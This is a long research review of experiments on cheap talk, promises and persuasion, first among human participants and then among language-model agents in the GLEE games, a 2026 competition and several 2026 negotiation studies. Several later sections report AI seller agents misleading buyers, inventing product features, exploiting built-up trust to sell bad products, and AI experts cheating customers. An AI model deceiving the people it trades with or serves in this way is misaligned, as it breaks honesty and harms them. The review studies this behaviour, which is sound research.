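*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separates the effect of making a promise from the effect of the other person's expectations. Students in Jena were paired, and each sent the other two typed messages of at most 90 characters. The computer then gave one of them the same choice that B faced, in euros. In half the pairs, Vanberg replaced the other person with a stranger from another conversation. The student making the choice knew about the switch and could read the stranger's earlier chat, but the stranger knew only that a switch was possible.

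Among students who had promised to roll, 73 percent did so when they stayed with the partner they had promised, but only 54 percent did when they were switched to a partner who had received the same promise from someone else. Their beliefs about what the partner expected were nearly the same in both cases, so a wish to avoid disappointing people can't alone explain the difference. Among students who had made no promise and stayed with their partner, 52 percent rolled.

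Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their promises to the person they made them to. In the theory, breaking a promise is as bad for them as losing some amount of money, and in this game rolling is the better choice if that amount is more than €4. In their next paper, Charness and Dufwenberg accepted that guilt over disappointing others' expectations and a dislike of lying probably both play a part.

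### Free text against ready-made promises

In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) repeated the trust game but gave B only two sheets of paper to choose from, one reading "I promise to choose Roll" and the other blank. This design helps show whether free-form text is necessary.

| | No message | Ready-made promise or blank | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A went in | 56% | 52% | 74% |
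| B rolled | 44% | 58% | 67% |
| Both | 25% | 29% | 50% |

(The 25 percent is what random pairing would produce on average. The 20 percent given earlier comes from the actual pairs.)

The ready-made promise had almost no effect, mainly because A players did not believe it. Of those who received one, 56 percent went in, the same share as with no message, compared with 92 percent of those who received a promise in B's own words. B players kept 61 percent of the ready-made promises and 75 percent of those in their own words, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason the ready-made promise had so little effect is that it was too easy to send. When the experimenters supplied the sentence, 85 percent of B players used it, but only 57 percent wrote a promise when they had to think of it themselves.

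The comparison is flawed because the instructions for the ready-made version stated that a promise was not binding, while in the earlier free-text sessions the experimenters usually made this clear only when answering questions aloud. Some of A's distrust may have come from this warning. Lorè and colleagues give their AI agents a similar warning, which may also have made them less trusting.

Other experiments, however, also suggest that free-form messages help more than restricted ones. Charness and Dufwenberg describe a trust game by Ben-Ner, Putterman and Ren in which players could exchange either numerical proposals alone or proposals and chat. Both helped, but adding chat helped substantially more. In the public goods games of Bochet and Putterman, ready-made promises were much less effective than free text unless players could also punish those who broke them. Hoenow and Pourviseh cite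 an experiment by Wilson and Sell in which players could only announce how much they intended to contribute. These groups contributed less than groups that could not communicate.

In the stag hunt, by contrast, a ready-made message can be enough. In an experiment by Charness, 35 percent of players chose to hunt the stag without messages, and 94 percent did so after a one-way message announcing that choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent message led to cooperation only 10 percent of the time. The first result supports Farrell and Rabin's view that talk helps stag hunters, which Aumann disputed. The two results suggest that free text matters most where the speaker has a reason to break a promise, because the listener then needs a reason to believe the plan as well as knowing what it is.

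### Bargaining over private valuations

The benchmark for bargaining is the theoretical limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated for evenly spread valuations, roughly 84 percent of the possible gains. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (Radner and Schotter, 1989) reports eight experiments in which both sides named a price in secret. Participants captured a large part of the gains, and their bids broadly followed the straight-line pattern of the equilibrium that reaches the limit.

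In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), buyers and sellers could communicate before naming their prices. Efficiency rose above the equilibrium level, most of all when they met face to face, because pairs settled on a single price that reflected both valuations. In the earlier example of a missed sale, the object was worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer. If they tell each other their valuations and both name 0.5, they trade and gain 0.1 each.

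The theorem still holds, because it concerns traders who will misstate their valuation whenever that gets them a better deal. A buyer who hears that the object is worth 0.4 to the seller could pretend to value it at 0.45 and get a better price. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, Saran reconciles the theory with the experiments by assuming that a small share of people always tell the truth. Their presence can also change how selfish traders talk, because a trader who bluffs too hard may lose a good deal with an honest partner.

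Talk doesn't make everyone honest, though. *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018) uses valuations that allow even selfish traders to complete every worthwhile sale. The object cost the seller either 10 or 70 and was worth either 30 or 90 to the buyer. In the efficient equilibrium, a seller with the low cost and a buyer with the low value both name 30, and the other two types both name 70. Without talk, people missed some of these sales. Face-to-face conversation raised efficiency, and successful pairs again revealed their valuations or agreed on one price. But some traders misstated their valuations, which sometimes led to deadlock, so pairs still missed some worthwhile sales.

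Talk did better than theory predicted in one experiment and worse than theory allows in the other. The same mix of honest and dishonest traders can explain both results. Partial honesty leads to less waste than an equilibrium that requires some, but it doesn't eliminate waste where an equilibrium could.

More efficient bargaining need not be more equal. *Communication in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups in which one member proposes how to divide a budget. Theory predicts that the proposer will take a much larger share than anyone else, but proposers in earlier laboratory experiments had generally taken less than predicted. In this experiment, free talk let proposers take a much larger share.

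### Telling the truth about private facts

A buyer cannot check a seller's valuation, and people are more truthful about such private facts than self-interest requires. Charness and Dufwenberg cite work by Gneezy showing that people hold back from deceiving others even when nobody can punish the deception. They also cite an experiment by Brandts and Charness in which players punished a selfish act much more often if the other person had lied about it first.

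Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the model of a biased sender in the laboratory. As the theory predicts, messages carried less information when the interests of sender and receiver were further apart. But senders revealed more than they would even in the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied more on the messages. People therefore gained something from talk about facts they could not check, though they gained less when the sender had more reason to mislead.

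Talk helps more when rules prevent lying. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied whether senders could make false statements and how firmly they were bound to a plan for their messages. People responded to commitment in the direction theory predicts. They also passed on more information when the rules prevented false statements, by a margin the theory does not predict.

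The wording of a question can also affect honesty. Possajennikov and Saran asked some traders to state their valuation and others to name a price, though the two kinds of answer had the same consequences. Only a stated valuation can be false, and some traders were more honest when asked for one. The change was too small to affect how much of the gains from trade the pairs captured.

### Typed, anonymous talk

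Two strangers who type to each other in their own words are the closest human match to a pair of AI agents. Balliet's average for written messages, 0.46 standard deviations, suggests that they increase cooperation less than half as much as talking face to face. That average covers experiments published up to about 2010, and some of the early ones used media that people found awkward. In a 1996 study by Rocco and Warglien, electronic messages helped far less than conversation, and most participants spent their time typing over each other instead of reading and replying.

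More recent evidence suggests much of the gap between talking in person and by text has closed. In *Facebook-to-Facebook*, Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2015) had groups of four American students play ten rounds of a public goods game, talk for ten minutes in new groups, and play ten more rounds. Some talked around a table, some used a Facebook group that showed their names and photographs, and some used a plain text chat that identified them only by number. They talked most around the table, but the anonymous chat raised cooperation just as much, and it worked as well in a trust game. Abatayo and colleagues think young adults have learned to do by text what earlier participants could do only in person.

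The evidence is mixed on whether talk helps when people can't see each other. In a public goods experiment by Brosig and colleagues (cited by He and colleagues), communication helped only when the four players could see each other. But in work by Bochet and colleagues (cited by Abatayo and colleagues), an anonymous chat room did almost as well as meeting in person.

Short written messages to a stranger can also have a large effect. One handwritten note raised joint cooperation by 30 points in the trust game of Charness and Dufwenberg. In a version of Vanberg's game without partner switching, the share of students who rolled rose from 51 to 74 percent with messages of at most 90 characters. Concern about what the experimenters might think does not seem to explain such results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that a rerun of the trust game under a double-blind procedure, designed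 to remove that concern, gave results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

Anonymous text can therefore provide much of the benefit of a conversation in a social dilemma, provided that people can use their own words and make promises. The evidence that text helps is weaker for bargaining, because the largest gains there came from meeting face to face.

If AI agents respond to talk as people do, these findings roughly indicate what to expect from the AI experiments. Lorè and colleagues give each agent one sentence and forbid it to disclose its intended action. This is similar to the condition in which He and colleagues banned promises and cooperation reached 43 percent instead of 77 percent, but the agents have far less room to talk, so a small effect would not show that talk between AI agents is useless. Seyedin and colleagues let their agents write freely in a public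 goods game, which is closer to the anonymous chat that worked well for students. In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, the agents may need only one word to coordinate.

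## In which games does free text help AI agents, and in which does it harm them?

Free text helped language-model agents slightly when they divided a sum of money, made almost no difference when they haggled over a price, and did a lot of harm when a seller tried to persuade a buyer. These results come from GLEE, a study first posted in 2024, in which Shapira and colleagues ran all three kinds of game with and without free text. The revised version covers 13 models from 2024 and 2025, all now old, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B.

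### How the comparison works

Shapira and colleagues built 1,320 configurations by combining every value of a few settings. The 384 bargaining configurations vary the size of the sum, how fast it loses value for each player, whether the players know each other's rate of loss, and whether they face a known limit of 12 rounds or a distant one they aren't told about. The 576 haggling configurations vary the two players' valuations, whether each knows the other's, and the number of rounds. The settings in the 360 persuasion configurations include how many products are good, what a good one is worth to the buyer, whether the seller knows that value, and whether the same buyer returns each round. Every combination comes in one version with free text and one without.

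The 13 models can form 169 pairs, counting each order of roles and pairs of the same model. They played about 80,000 games and wrote about 230,000 messages. Since no pair played every configuration, a raw average could reflect which models happened to meet in which game. Shapira and colleagues therefore fitted a linear regression for each game and each measure. Each regression estimates a score by adding up contributions from each player's model, settings such as the size of the sum, and a "market" condition, which combines whether text is allowed, who knows what, and either the number of rounds or the type of buyer. The effect of text is the estimate for a condition with text minus the estimate for the otherwise identical condition without it.

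This is good evidence about each game separately, because text varies independently of the other settings. But it is evidence about averages, and the regression's predictions of efficiency in a single game are typically off by 13 points out of 100 in bargaining and 39 in persuasion.

The regression also estimates a single text effect for all 13 models together, so it can't show whether text harmed the stronger models less. That is the most important thing to know before applying the results to newer models. The choice of model did affect earnings in persuasion, where buyers running on Mistral Large earned 28 points more, on the study's scale, than buyers running on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Pairing a model with a copy of itself did not change how efficient or fair the games were.

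### What counts as efficient and fair

In bargaining, efficiency is the fraction of the sum that survives delay, so Alice and Bob's even split in round two scores 0.95. Players who never agree score 0. If p is Alice's share of the agreed split, fairness is

1 − 4 × (p − ½)².

An even split scores 1, a 60–40 split scores 0.96, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and a split that gives one player everything scores 0. Because the gap is squared, moderate inequality barely lowers the score. Failure to agree counts as perfectly fair because both players get nothing.

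Haggling is efficient if the object ends up with whoever values it more and neither side trades at a loss. Each game scores either 1 or 0. Fairness depends on how far the price lies from the midpoint of the two valuations:

1 − 4 × ((price − midpoint) ÷ M)²,

where M is the scale of the prices, such as $10,000. Suppose the object is worth $8,000 to the seller and $12,000 to the buyer, so the midpoint is $10,000. A price of $12,000 hands the seller the whole $4,000 gain, yet it scores 0.84. Taking everything scores 0 in bargaining, so a point of fairness means something quite different in the two games.

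No sale again counts as perfectly fair, and it is efficient whenever the object is worth at least as much to the seller as to the buyer. The buyer and seller each value the object at 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.5 times M, and that is true in ten of the 16 possible combinations. Agents that never traded would therefore be efficient in 62.5 percent of the configurations and perfectly fair in all of them.

In persuasion games, efficiency is the share of good products that the buyer buys, and fairness is the share of bad products that the buyer refuses. If 10 of 20 products are good, and the buyer buys eight good ones and three bad ones, efficiency is 0.8 and fairness is 0.7. Buying everything gives an efficiency of 1 and a fairness of 0, and buying nothing gives the reverse.

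### The effect of text

These are the changes, in percentage points, when Shapira and colleagues allowed free text:

| Game | Condition | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a sum | delay costs known, 12 rounds | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| | delay costs known, no known end | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| | delay costs hidden, 12 rounds | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| | delay costs hidden, no known end | +0.6 | +1.6 |
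| Haggling | valuations known, 1 round | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| | valuations known, 10 rounds | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| | valuations known, no known end | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| | valuations hidden, 1 round | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| | valuations hidden, 10 rounds | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| | valuations hidden, no known end | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Persuasion | seller knows buyer's value, same buyer | −13.6 | −12.7 |
| | seller knows buyer's value, new buyer each round | −19.0 | −22.0 |
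| | seller doesn't know it, same buyer | −9.0 | −2.2 |
| | seller doesn't know it, new buyer each round | −11.5 | −15.6 |

The 95 percent margins for efficiency and fairness are both roughly half a point in bargaining and about 2.5 points in persuasion. In haggling, they are 1.7 points for efficiency and 0.3 for fairness. Strictly, these margins apply to comparisons with a single baseline condition in each game, so they are only a guide for most rows.

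The gains in bargaining are real but small. One round of delay costs a player 8.75 percent on average in these configurations. The average efficiency gain of 1.2 points is equivalent to about 13 pairs in every 100 agreeing one round sooner, or one or two more pairs in every 100 agreeing at all. The gain in fairness can't come from extra breakdowns, because those would have lowered efficiency. Surprisingly, text raised efficiency most when both players knew the costs of delay, the case in which Rubinstein's model gives talk no role.

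In haggling, all six estimates for efficiency are negative, but only one is larger than its margin of error. The averages may hide somewhat larger effects, because a sale is worth making in only six of the 16 combinations of valuations. A fall of 1 point overall could therefore mean that agents completed 2.7 percent fewer of the worthwhile sales. Fairness scores also barely change when the price is lopsided. Near-zero effects in this game are thus weaker evidence than they seem that text has no effect.

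The harm was different in persuasion games, where free text made buyers worse at telling good products from bad. Efficiency and fairness both fell, which a change in trust alone would not explain. More trusting buyers would have bought more good products and more bad ones, raising efficiency and lowering fairness, and more suspicious buyers would have done the opposite. The gap between the rates at which buyers bought good and bad products shrank by 11 to 41 points, depending on the condition.

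Text did more damage when a new buyer arrived each round than when the same buyer returned. New buyers see how often earlier buyers bought and how often they got a bad product, but not what the seller wrote to them. They therefore can't learn, as a returning buyer can, that this seller's "solid choice" tends to mean a bad product. That would explain the difference, though GLEE has no condition that tests it.

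### Two claims that the estimates contradict

Shapira and colleagues' estimates don't support the claim in their discussion that allowing messages made haggling fairer. Fairness rose in three of the six conditions, fell in two and stayed the same in one, and both falls were larger than any of the rises. The average change was −0.2 points.

They also write that in bargaining, full information lowers efficiency and fairness only when the agents can exchange text. But it lowered both either way:

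| Effect of revealing delay costs | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Without text, 12 rounds | −2.9 | −3.8 |
| Without text, no known end | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| With text, 12 rounds | −1.6 | −3.5 |
| With text, no known end | −1.2 | −3.5 |

If anything, text reduced the loss of efficiency. This matters because Shapira and colleagues cite the supposed interaction as a reason to doubt economic theories that leave language out.

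In persuasion, the effect of giving sellers more information depended on whether they could use free text, though the paper doesn't remark on this. When sellers could send only a one-bit message, telling them what a good product was worth to the buyer raised fairness by 13.4 points with a returning buyer and by 5.9 points with new ones. With free text, the same information changed fairness by +2.9 and −0.5 points. It also raised efficiency by 3.2 and 5.2 points with one-bit messages, but slightly lowered it with free text.

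### The ground-truth hypothesis

Shapira and colleagues suggest that whether free text helps or harms depends on whether the game has a ground truth, an objective fact such as the quality of a product. When it does, a seller can earn trust by being right repeatedly, so free text adds little and may act as noise. They see no ground truth in bargaining and haggling, so agents there need language to signal their intentions and find a deal that suits both. They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiment wasn't designed to test it.

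Text didn't help agents agree on a price when haggling, which counts against the hypothesis that agents need language wherever there is no fact to check. Haggling arguably does involve facts, though, since each side can lie about its valuation. If so, text should do worse when valuations are hidden than when both sides know them.

Text had better estimated effects on efficiency when players knew each other's valuations or delay costs. In haggling, it lowered efficiency by an average of 1.4 points when valuations were hidden and 0.6 points when they were known. In bargaining, it raised efficiency by 0.6 points when delay costs were hidden and by 1.6 to 1.9 when they were known. The haggling difference is well within the margin of error, and fairness in bargaining shows no such pattern. Hidden valuations also differ from product quality in the persuasion game, which the buyer learns after each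 round. Nobody in the haggling game ever learns the other side's hidden valuation, so no one can build a reputation for stating it honestly. Economic theory and several other experiments address more directly whether it matters that a claim can be checked.

The comparison across games has a more basic flaw, because free text accompanies a precise offer in bargaining and haggling but replaces the one-bit message in persuasion. An agent that had to bargain in prose alone, with no separate field for the numbers, might well do worse than one that exchanged bare offers. A seller who could add a sentence to a one-bit recommendation might do no harm. The switch from a clear signal to a vague one can explain why buyers do worse in persuasion, without the idea of ground truth.

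Another explanation is that text helps to the extent that the two sides want the same thing. Two players splitting a shrinking sum disagree about shares, but both lose from delay, so both have a reason to use words to settle quickly. The seller in the persuasion game gains even from bad sales, and richer language gives it more ways to make them. This explanation fits the bargaining and persuasion results as well as the ground-truth account does.

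The games also differ in other ways. Both players write in bargaining, but only the seller writes in persuasion. A bargaining game ends with one deal, while a persuasion game contains 20 separate purchases, so a misunderstanding can recur in each one. Bargaining scores measure money, and persuasion scores measure purchasing decisions. With only three games and this many differences, almost any explanation that puts persuasion at one end and bargaining at the other will fit the results.

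To separate these explanations, experimenters would need to change one feature of a game at a time. They could keep the persuasion game but never tell the buyer whether the product was good, so the buyer couldn't check the seller's record. They could pay the seller only for good products, which would remove the conflict of interest while still letting the buyer learn whether the product was good. Or they could add free text to the one-bit recommendation instead of replacing it, which would make the baseline comparable with the one in bargaining. GLEE includes none of these variants, so its results show that text hurt buyers in one persuasion game, but not why.

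### The August 2026 competition

Much newer agents have since played the same games in the GLEE Competition (2026), an official event of a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The competition ran online from 1 to 29 August and offered $6,000 in prizes. Entrants' agents played live against one another and against human players, and the competition ranked each account by its best agent.

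We can't tell from the ratings whether text still has the effects that Shapira and colleagues measured. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the competition rated each agent on its own payoff, compared with what others earned in the same role and configuration. A deal that created more value for both sides earned no extra credit. An agent's rating could also change when its competitors changed. In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) report that their bargaining agent climbed to fourth place on 29 August and lost nearly 400 rating points within a day, although its play hadn't changed.

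The winning agent, built by Fu and colleagues, barely used language. A coding agent running on GPT-5.5 rewrote the playing program between games, over 725 versions, and the finished program chose nearly all its moves by explicit rules and calculations. In the 1,112 games that Fu and colleagues examined closely, no language model wrote any of the agent's messages. Earlier in development, they had let a language model make some decisions. Its choices matched the program's in 184 of 185 purchases, and the coding agent then handed those decisions to the program.

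The coding agent deleted a rule that made the bargaining program accept certain offers if the opponent's message announced a final offer or a readiness to close, so this cheap talk no longer triggered acceptance. In the persuasion game, where the program had to send messages, it learned to recommend bad products until it made its first sale, and later to sell a bad product once it had built up trust.

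The agent in Srivastava and Aqlan's *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) also relied on fixed rules and message templates, with no language model during play. Persuasion was its best game, which they attribute to a field of opponents "whose sellers lie and buyers under-trust". As a buyer, the agent was warier of sellers who wrote text than of sellers who sent one-bit messages. Unless buying blind was profitable, it stopped buying after one bad purchase from any seller who wrote text. It applied the same rule to one-bit sellers only where good products were worth little.

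Other entrants used a language model during play. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, combined fixed rules with Claude Sonnet 5 and recorded 298,357 games. Among the same field of players, they classified 45 percent of opponents as hard-liners in haggling, 11 percent in bargaining and 10 percent in persuasion. They also tested a policy that adapted to how each opponent had been playing. In persuasion, it seemed to help only when it changed the message or the purchase itself, and even then the gain of 5.9 percentile points could be due to chance.

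In *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, Arnold (2026) used a solver to choose the numbers and Gemini 3.7 Flash to write the accompanying messages, then checked which kinds of moral appeal were associated with success. In persuasion, buyers bought after 66 percent of messages that appealed mainly to loyalty and 31 percent of those that appealed to care. But about half the "care" messages honestly advised the buyer not to buy. Among actual sales pitches, the rates were 68 percent for loyalty and 50 percent for care. In bargaining, acceptance varied only from 12 to 18 percent by type of appeal, and in haggling from 3 to 5 percent, a difference that could be chance.

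Arnold argues that words matter most when the other side has no other information. A buyer of unseen products must judge by the seller's message, while a haggler can look at the price. This would explain the size of GLEE's text effects in the three games, but not their direction, and it doesn't use ground truth. The evidence is only correlational, because the agent chose its appeals based on what had worked before.

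Galat and Rizoiu ran a better test by assigning the wording at random. In their persuasion games with text, the seller used a standard template, a more rhetorical message, or a bare "Yes." or "No." Sellers did about as well with the bare word as with the template (a difference of 0.1 points). They sold 4.4 points less with the rhetorical message, though the margin of error just includes zero. If elaborate prose were what confused buyers, sellers should have done better with the bare word than with the template.

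The experiment by Galat and Rizoiu also allows a rough comparison of free text with the one-bit message. The researchers randomly varied how many bad products the seller recommended. One group of sellers recommended every product, good or bad, so their messages gave buyers no way to tell the two apart. In the configurations used for this group, a buyer would profit on average from buying every product without knowing its quality. Buyers bought 84 percent of the products when the recommendation was a one-bit message and 76 percent when it was text. Judging by the reported margins, the gap is about twice its standard error. With text, buyers bought fewer products of both kinds, so they missed more good ones and avoided more bad ones.

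That effect is milder than the one in GLEE, where text also made buyers worse at telling good products from bad. The buyers here were a shifting mixture of people, language models and hand-written programs, so this isn't a clean replication. But most of the text these sellers sent was template sentences and one-word answers, so some buyers in 2026 seem to have trusted a recommendation less merely because it arrived as text.

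## Does it matter whether a claim can be checked?

Shapira and colleagues suggest that free text does harm when there is a fact to check. This could mean that the fact exists but the buyer never learns it, that the buyer learns it after paying, or that the buyer can check the claim before paying. In theory, these three cases lead to very different results, and a small persuasion game shows why.

In this version of GLEE's game, half the products are good. The price is 1, a good product is worth 1.2 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing. The seller knows the quality and earns 1 from every sale. The average product is worth 0.6, so a buyer who learns nothing about the quality should refuse to buy.

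### One game under different rules

Suppose the seller and buyer meet once and the seller can say anything. The seller would call every product good, so the buyer would ignore its claims, and no equilibrium leads to a sale. This babbling outcome hurts the seller too, because it would earn 0.5 per product if it were honest and the buyer believed it.

Now suppose the seller can commit, by publishing a rule for its recommendations that it cannot later break. The rule recommends every good product and a share q of the bad ones. Out of 100 products, that makes 50 good recommendations and 50q bad ones. A buyer who follows them gains 0.2 on each good product and loses 1 on each bad one, so buying is worthwhile only if

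50 × 0.2 ≥ 50q × 1, or q ≤ 0.2.

The seller recommends one in five of the bad products, the highest share that buyers will tolerate. It sells 60 products, and the buyer's gain of 10 on the good ones cancels the loss of 10 on the bad ones. Srivastava and Aqlan used this calculation in their competition agent and took the formula from a 2011 model by Kamenica and Gentzkow. If p is the share of products that are good, v the value of a good one and c the price, the share of bad products the seller recommends is q = p(v − c) ÷ ((1 − p)c), up to a maximum of 1.

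Finally, suppose sellers can stay silent but cannot make false claims. Sellers with good products will say so to make the sale, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's product is bad. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this argument in 1981, and it extends to many grades of quality. Say there are four equally common grades, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 2.50, so sellers of the two best grades would do better by revealing their quality. The remaining silent products would then be worth 1.50 on average, so sellers of the grade worth 2 would do better by revealing theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only sellers of the worst grade silent.

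| Rules | Good products sold | Bad products sold | Seller's income per product | Buyer's gain per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim allowed, one sale | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Seller commits to a rule | all | one in five | 0.6 | 0 |
| Claims must be true | all | none | 0.5 | 0.1 |

By GLEE's measures, commitment is perfectly efficient and scores 0.8 for fairness, yet buyers gain nothing from it. A rule against false claims produces the same total value and gives buyers a sixth of it. The rule also helps the seller, who would otherwise sell nothing. However, *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) notes that verifiability can help or hurt the sender, depending on the players' preferences. For example, if nine products in ten were good, buyers would buy without any message from the seller, and verifiable claims could only hurt the seller by ending its sales of bad products.

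Unravelling also needs proof to be available. Suppose one in five good products has lost the paperwork that proves its quality. Out of 100 products, half of them good, 10 good and 50 bad ones come without a claim, so a product without a claim is worth only 0.2 on average. Buyers are right to refuse these products, and the 10 good ones go unsold.

### When a record can replace commitment

A seller that can't commit may still be honest if it expects to sell again. Suppose the buyer learns the quality of each product after buying it, follows the seller's recommendations until one turns out to be false, and then never buys again. A seller with a bad product can lie and earn 1 now and nothing afterwards. If it tells the truth, it earns nothing now and 0.5 on average in every later round. With a chance d of another round each time, honesty pays if

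0.5 × d ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 1, or d ≥ 2/3.

At 70 percent, the future sales are worth 1.17, which is just enough. The buyer must also be able to recognise the seller and must stop buying after a lie. If any of these conditions fails, the threat of losing sales no longer deters the seller from lying, and the buyer loses this reason to believe the seller.

A record can make a seller honest, but the seller may still earn less than it would if it could commit. Suppose a new buyer arrives each round, sees the whole record and cares only about its own purchase. Buyers will believe the seller only if it tells the truth about at least four in five bad products. The seller will do this only if each lie loses it at least as much in later sales as the 1 it gains now. Lying then adds nothing to its total, so it can't average more than the 0.5 per product that an honest seller earns. In this case, buyers are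 better off with a seller who has a reputation to lose than with one who can commit.

A seller's record gives it less reason to be honest when the last round is known. With 20 rounds and the same trusting buyer, a seller does best to be honest through round 18 and to sell anything it can in round 20. In round 19, lying and waiting for the last round bring the same income. A buyer who foresees this refuses to buy in round 20, which removes the seller's reason to be honest in round 19, and the same reasoning rules out trust in every earlier round. Cooperation breaks down in the same way in social dilemmas with a known end.

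Srivastava and Aqlan built their seller for buyers who don't reason that far. Where the price and values made persuasion worthwhile, it lied only while a buyer who tracked its accuracy would still think a recommendation's chance of being true was safely above c ÷ v, which is 83 percent in the game here. This made it most honest early on, and it stopped being honest once too few rounds remained for buyers to punish it.

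### Can AI agents tell whom to believe?

All of this assumes that receivers draw the right conclusions from what they hear. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes two tests of whether AI agents do.

In one experiment, a Claude model makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody warns the model that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlap, so the liar eventually contradicts the honest ones. Anthropic compared the Claude models with a policy that averages all the reports and with one that ignores a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it.

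Newer models came closer to perfect detection. In the routing task, Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time even when the bad scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. The listener in this task can check a claim before acting on it, though only by comparing it with other claims. But the scouts follow a script, whereas a seller with something to gain would save its lies for matters that no other source could contradict. These scores may therefore overstate how well the models would cope with such a seller.

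In the other test, a "hidden profile" task, agents do worse if they are too sceptical. The facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option, while those favouring the right one are scattered among the members. Suppose four agents all know the same two points in favour of one job candidate, and each also knows a different point in favour of another. Each agent sees two points against one, but together they have four points for the second candidate and two for the first.

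Anthropic gave groups of four agents such choices in hiring, investment and property buying, let them discuss the options, and counted their votes. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 percent of the time. Groups of other Claude models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) also compares groups with a single fully informed agent, to separate failures of discussion from failures of individual reasoning.

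Human groups have this problem too. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups discussed shared information much more than information that only one member had. Nobody in such a group gains by lying, so in theory cheap talk could reveal everything, but a member may not mention the decisive fact, or the others may give it too little weight when it conflicts with an apparent consensus.

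Anthropic points out that making agents more suspicious would help them against lying scouts but hurt them in hidden profiles. Agents have to base their trust on the source and its incentives. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model doesn't have to sacrifice one ability for the other.

### Facts that the other side never learns

When buyers can't check sellers' claims, theory predicts that sellers will say whatever suits them and that buyers will ignore it. Recent experiments support the prediction about sellers better than the one about buyers.

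In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), agents haggled over groceries, exchanging free text and prices for up to six rounds. Each agent had a reservation price, the worst price it should accept. In some conditions, one agent knew both reservation prices and the other knew only a range for its opponent's. In one negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the seller, which could accept $1.29 for a bag of rice, proposed $1.95 as a "fair price".

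A judge model, GPT-5.2, rated the informed agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against their own interest). All five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for "misleading but technically true". The uninformed agents scored 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale for credulity, which is between weighing claims critically and tending to trust them. Absolute scores varied with the judge, but a second judge ranked the experiments almost identically for honesty. The misleading messages didn't bring the informed agents better prices.

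Buyers in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) were far more credulous. The study used four older models as both sellers and buyers: GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Buyers chose between an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features. Llama chose the dishonest listing almost every time, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini did so at least 95 percent of the time. Gemma was the most cautious, but it still chose the dishonest listing 80 percent of the time when only one feature was false.

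Sellers had a strong incentive to exploit this, and telling them to be honest made little difference. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the instruction on sellers under pressure to win sales. Between 43 and 93 percent of the features the sellers added were false, compared with 82 to 99 percent without the instruction. Only the wording that warned of a loss of reputation helped much, and only with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini.

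### Facts that come out after the sale

Buyers who learn the truth after paying can build a record of each seller, but AI buyers don't always use it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied repair-style services with GPT-5.1 agents that communicated only through prices and choices. A customer has a small or a big problem with equal probability, and only the expert knows which. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes a small problem, while the expensive one costs 6 and fixes either. A repair is worth 10 to the customer, who can instead stay out of the market and get 1.6.

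In markets of 16 rounds, Erlei and Meub varied whether customers could recognise an expert they had used before. When the experts had no stated objective, recognition raised the market's total income from $234 to $322. But when the experts were told to maximise their own payoff, recognition lowered income from about $15 to $9.75 per round, out of a possible $24. Customers in those markets earned $55 in total, although they would have earned $102 by staying away. They kept returning to cheap experts who had cheated them, so the experts had little reason to be honest even though customers could recognise them.

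Another rule let customers verify which treatment they had received, though not which one they had needed. In theory this is enough, because an expert can charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, earning 1 either way, and customers can see from the prices that it has no reason to cheat. GPT-5.1 customers didn't reason like this. In one-shot markets, self-interested experts charged 5 and 9 on average, which also gives equal profits, and no customers came. Experts without a stated objective charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and every customer came. Only a third rule, which obliged experts to fix the problem, brought in customers whatever the experts' objectives. In earlier one-shot experiments, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) found no successful trade between AI agents unless experts had this obligation.

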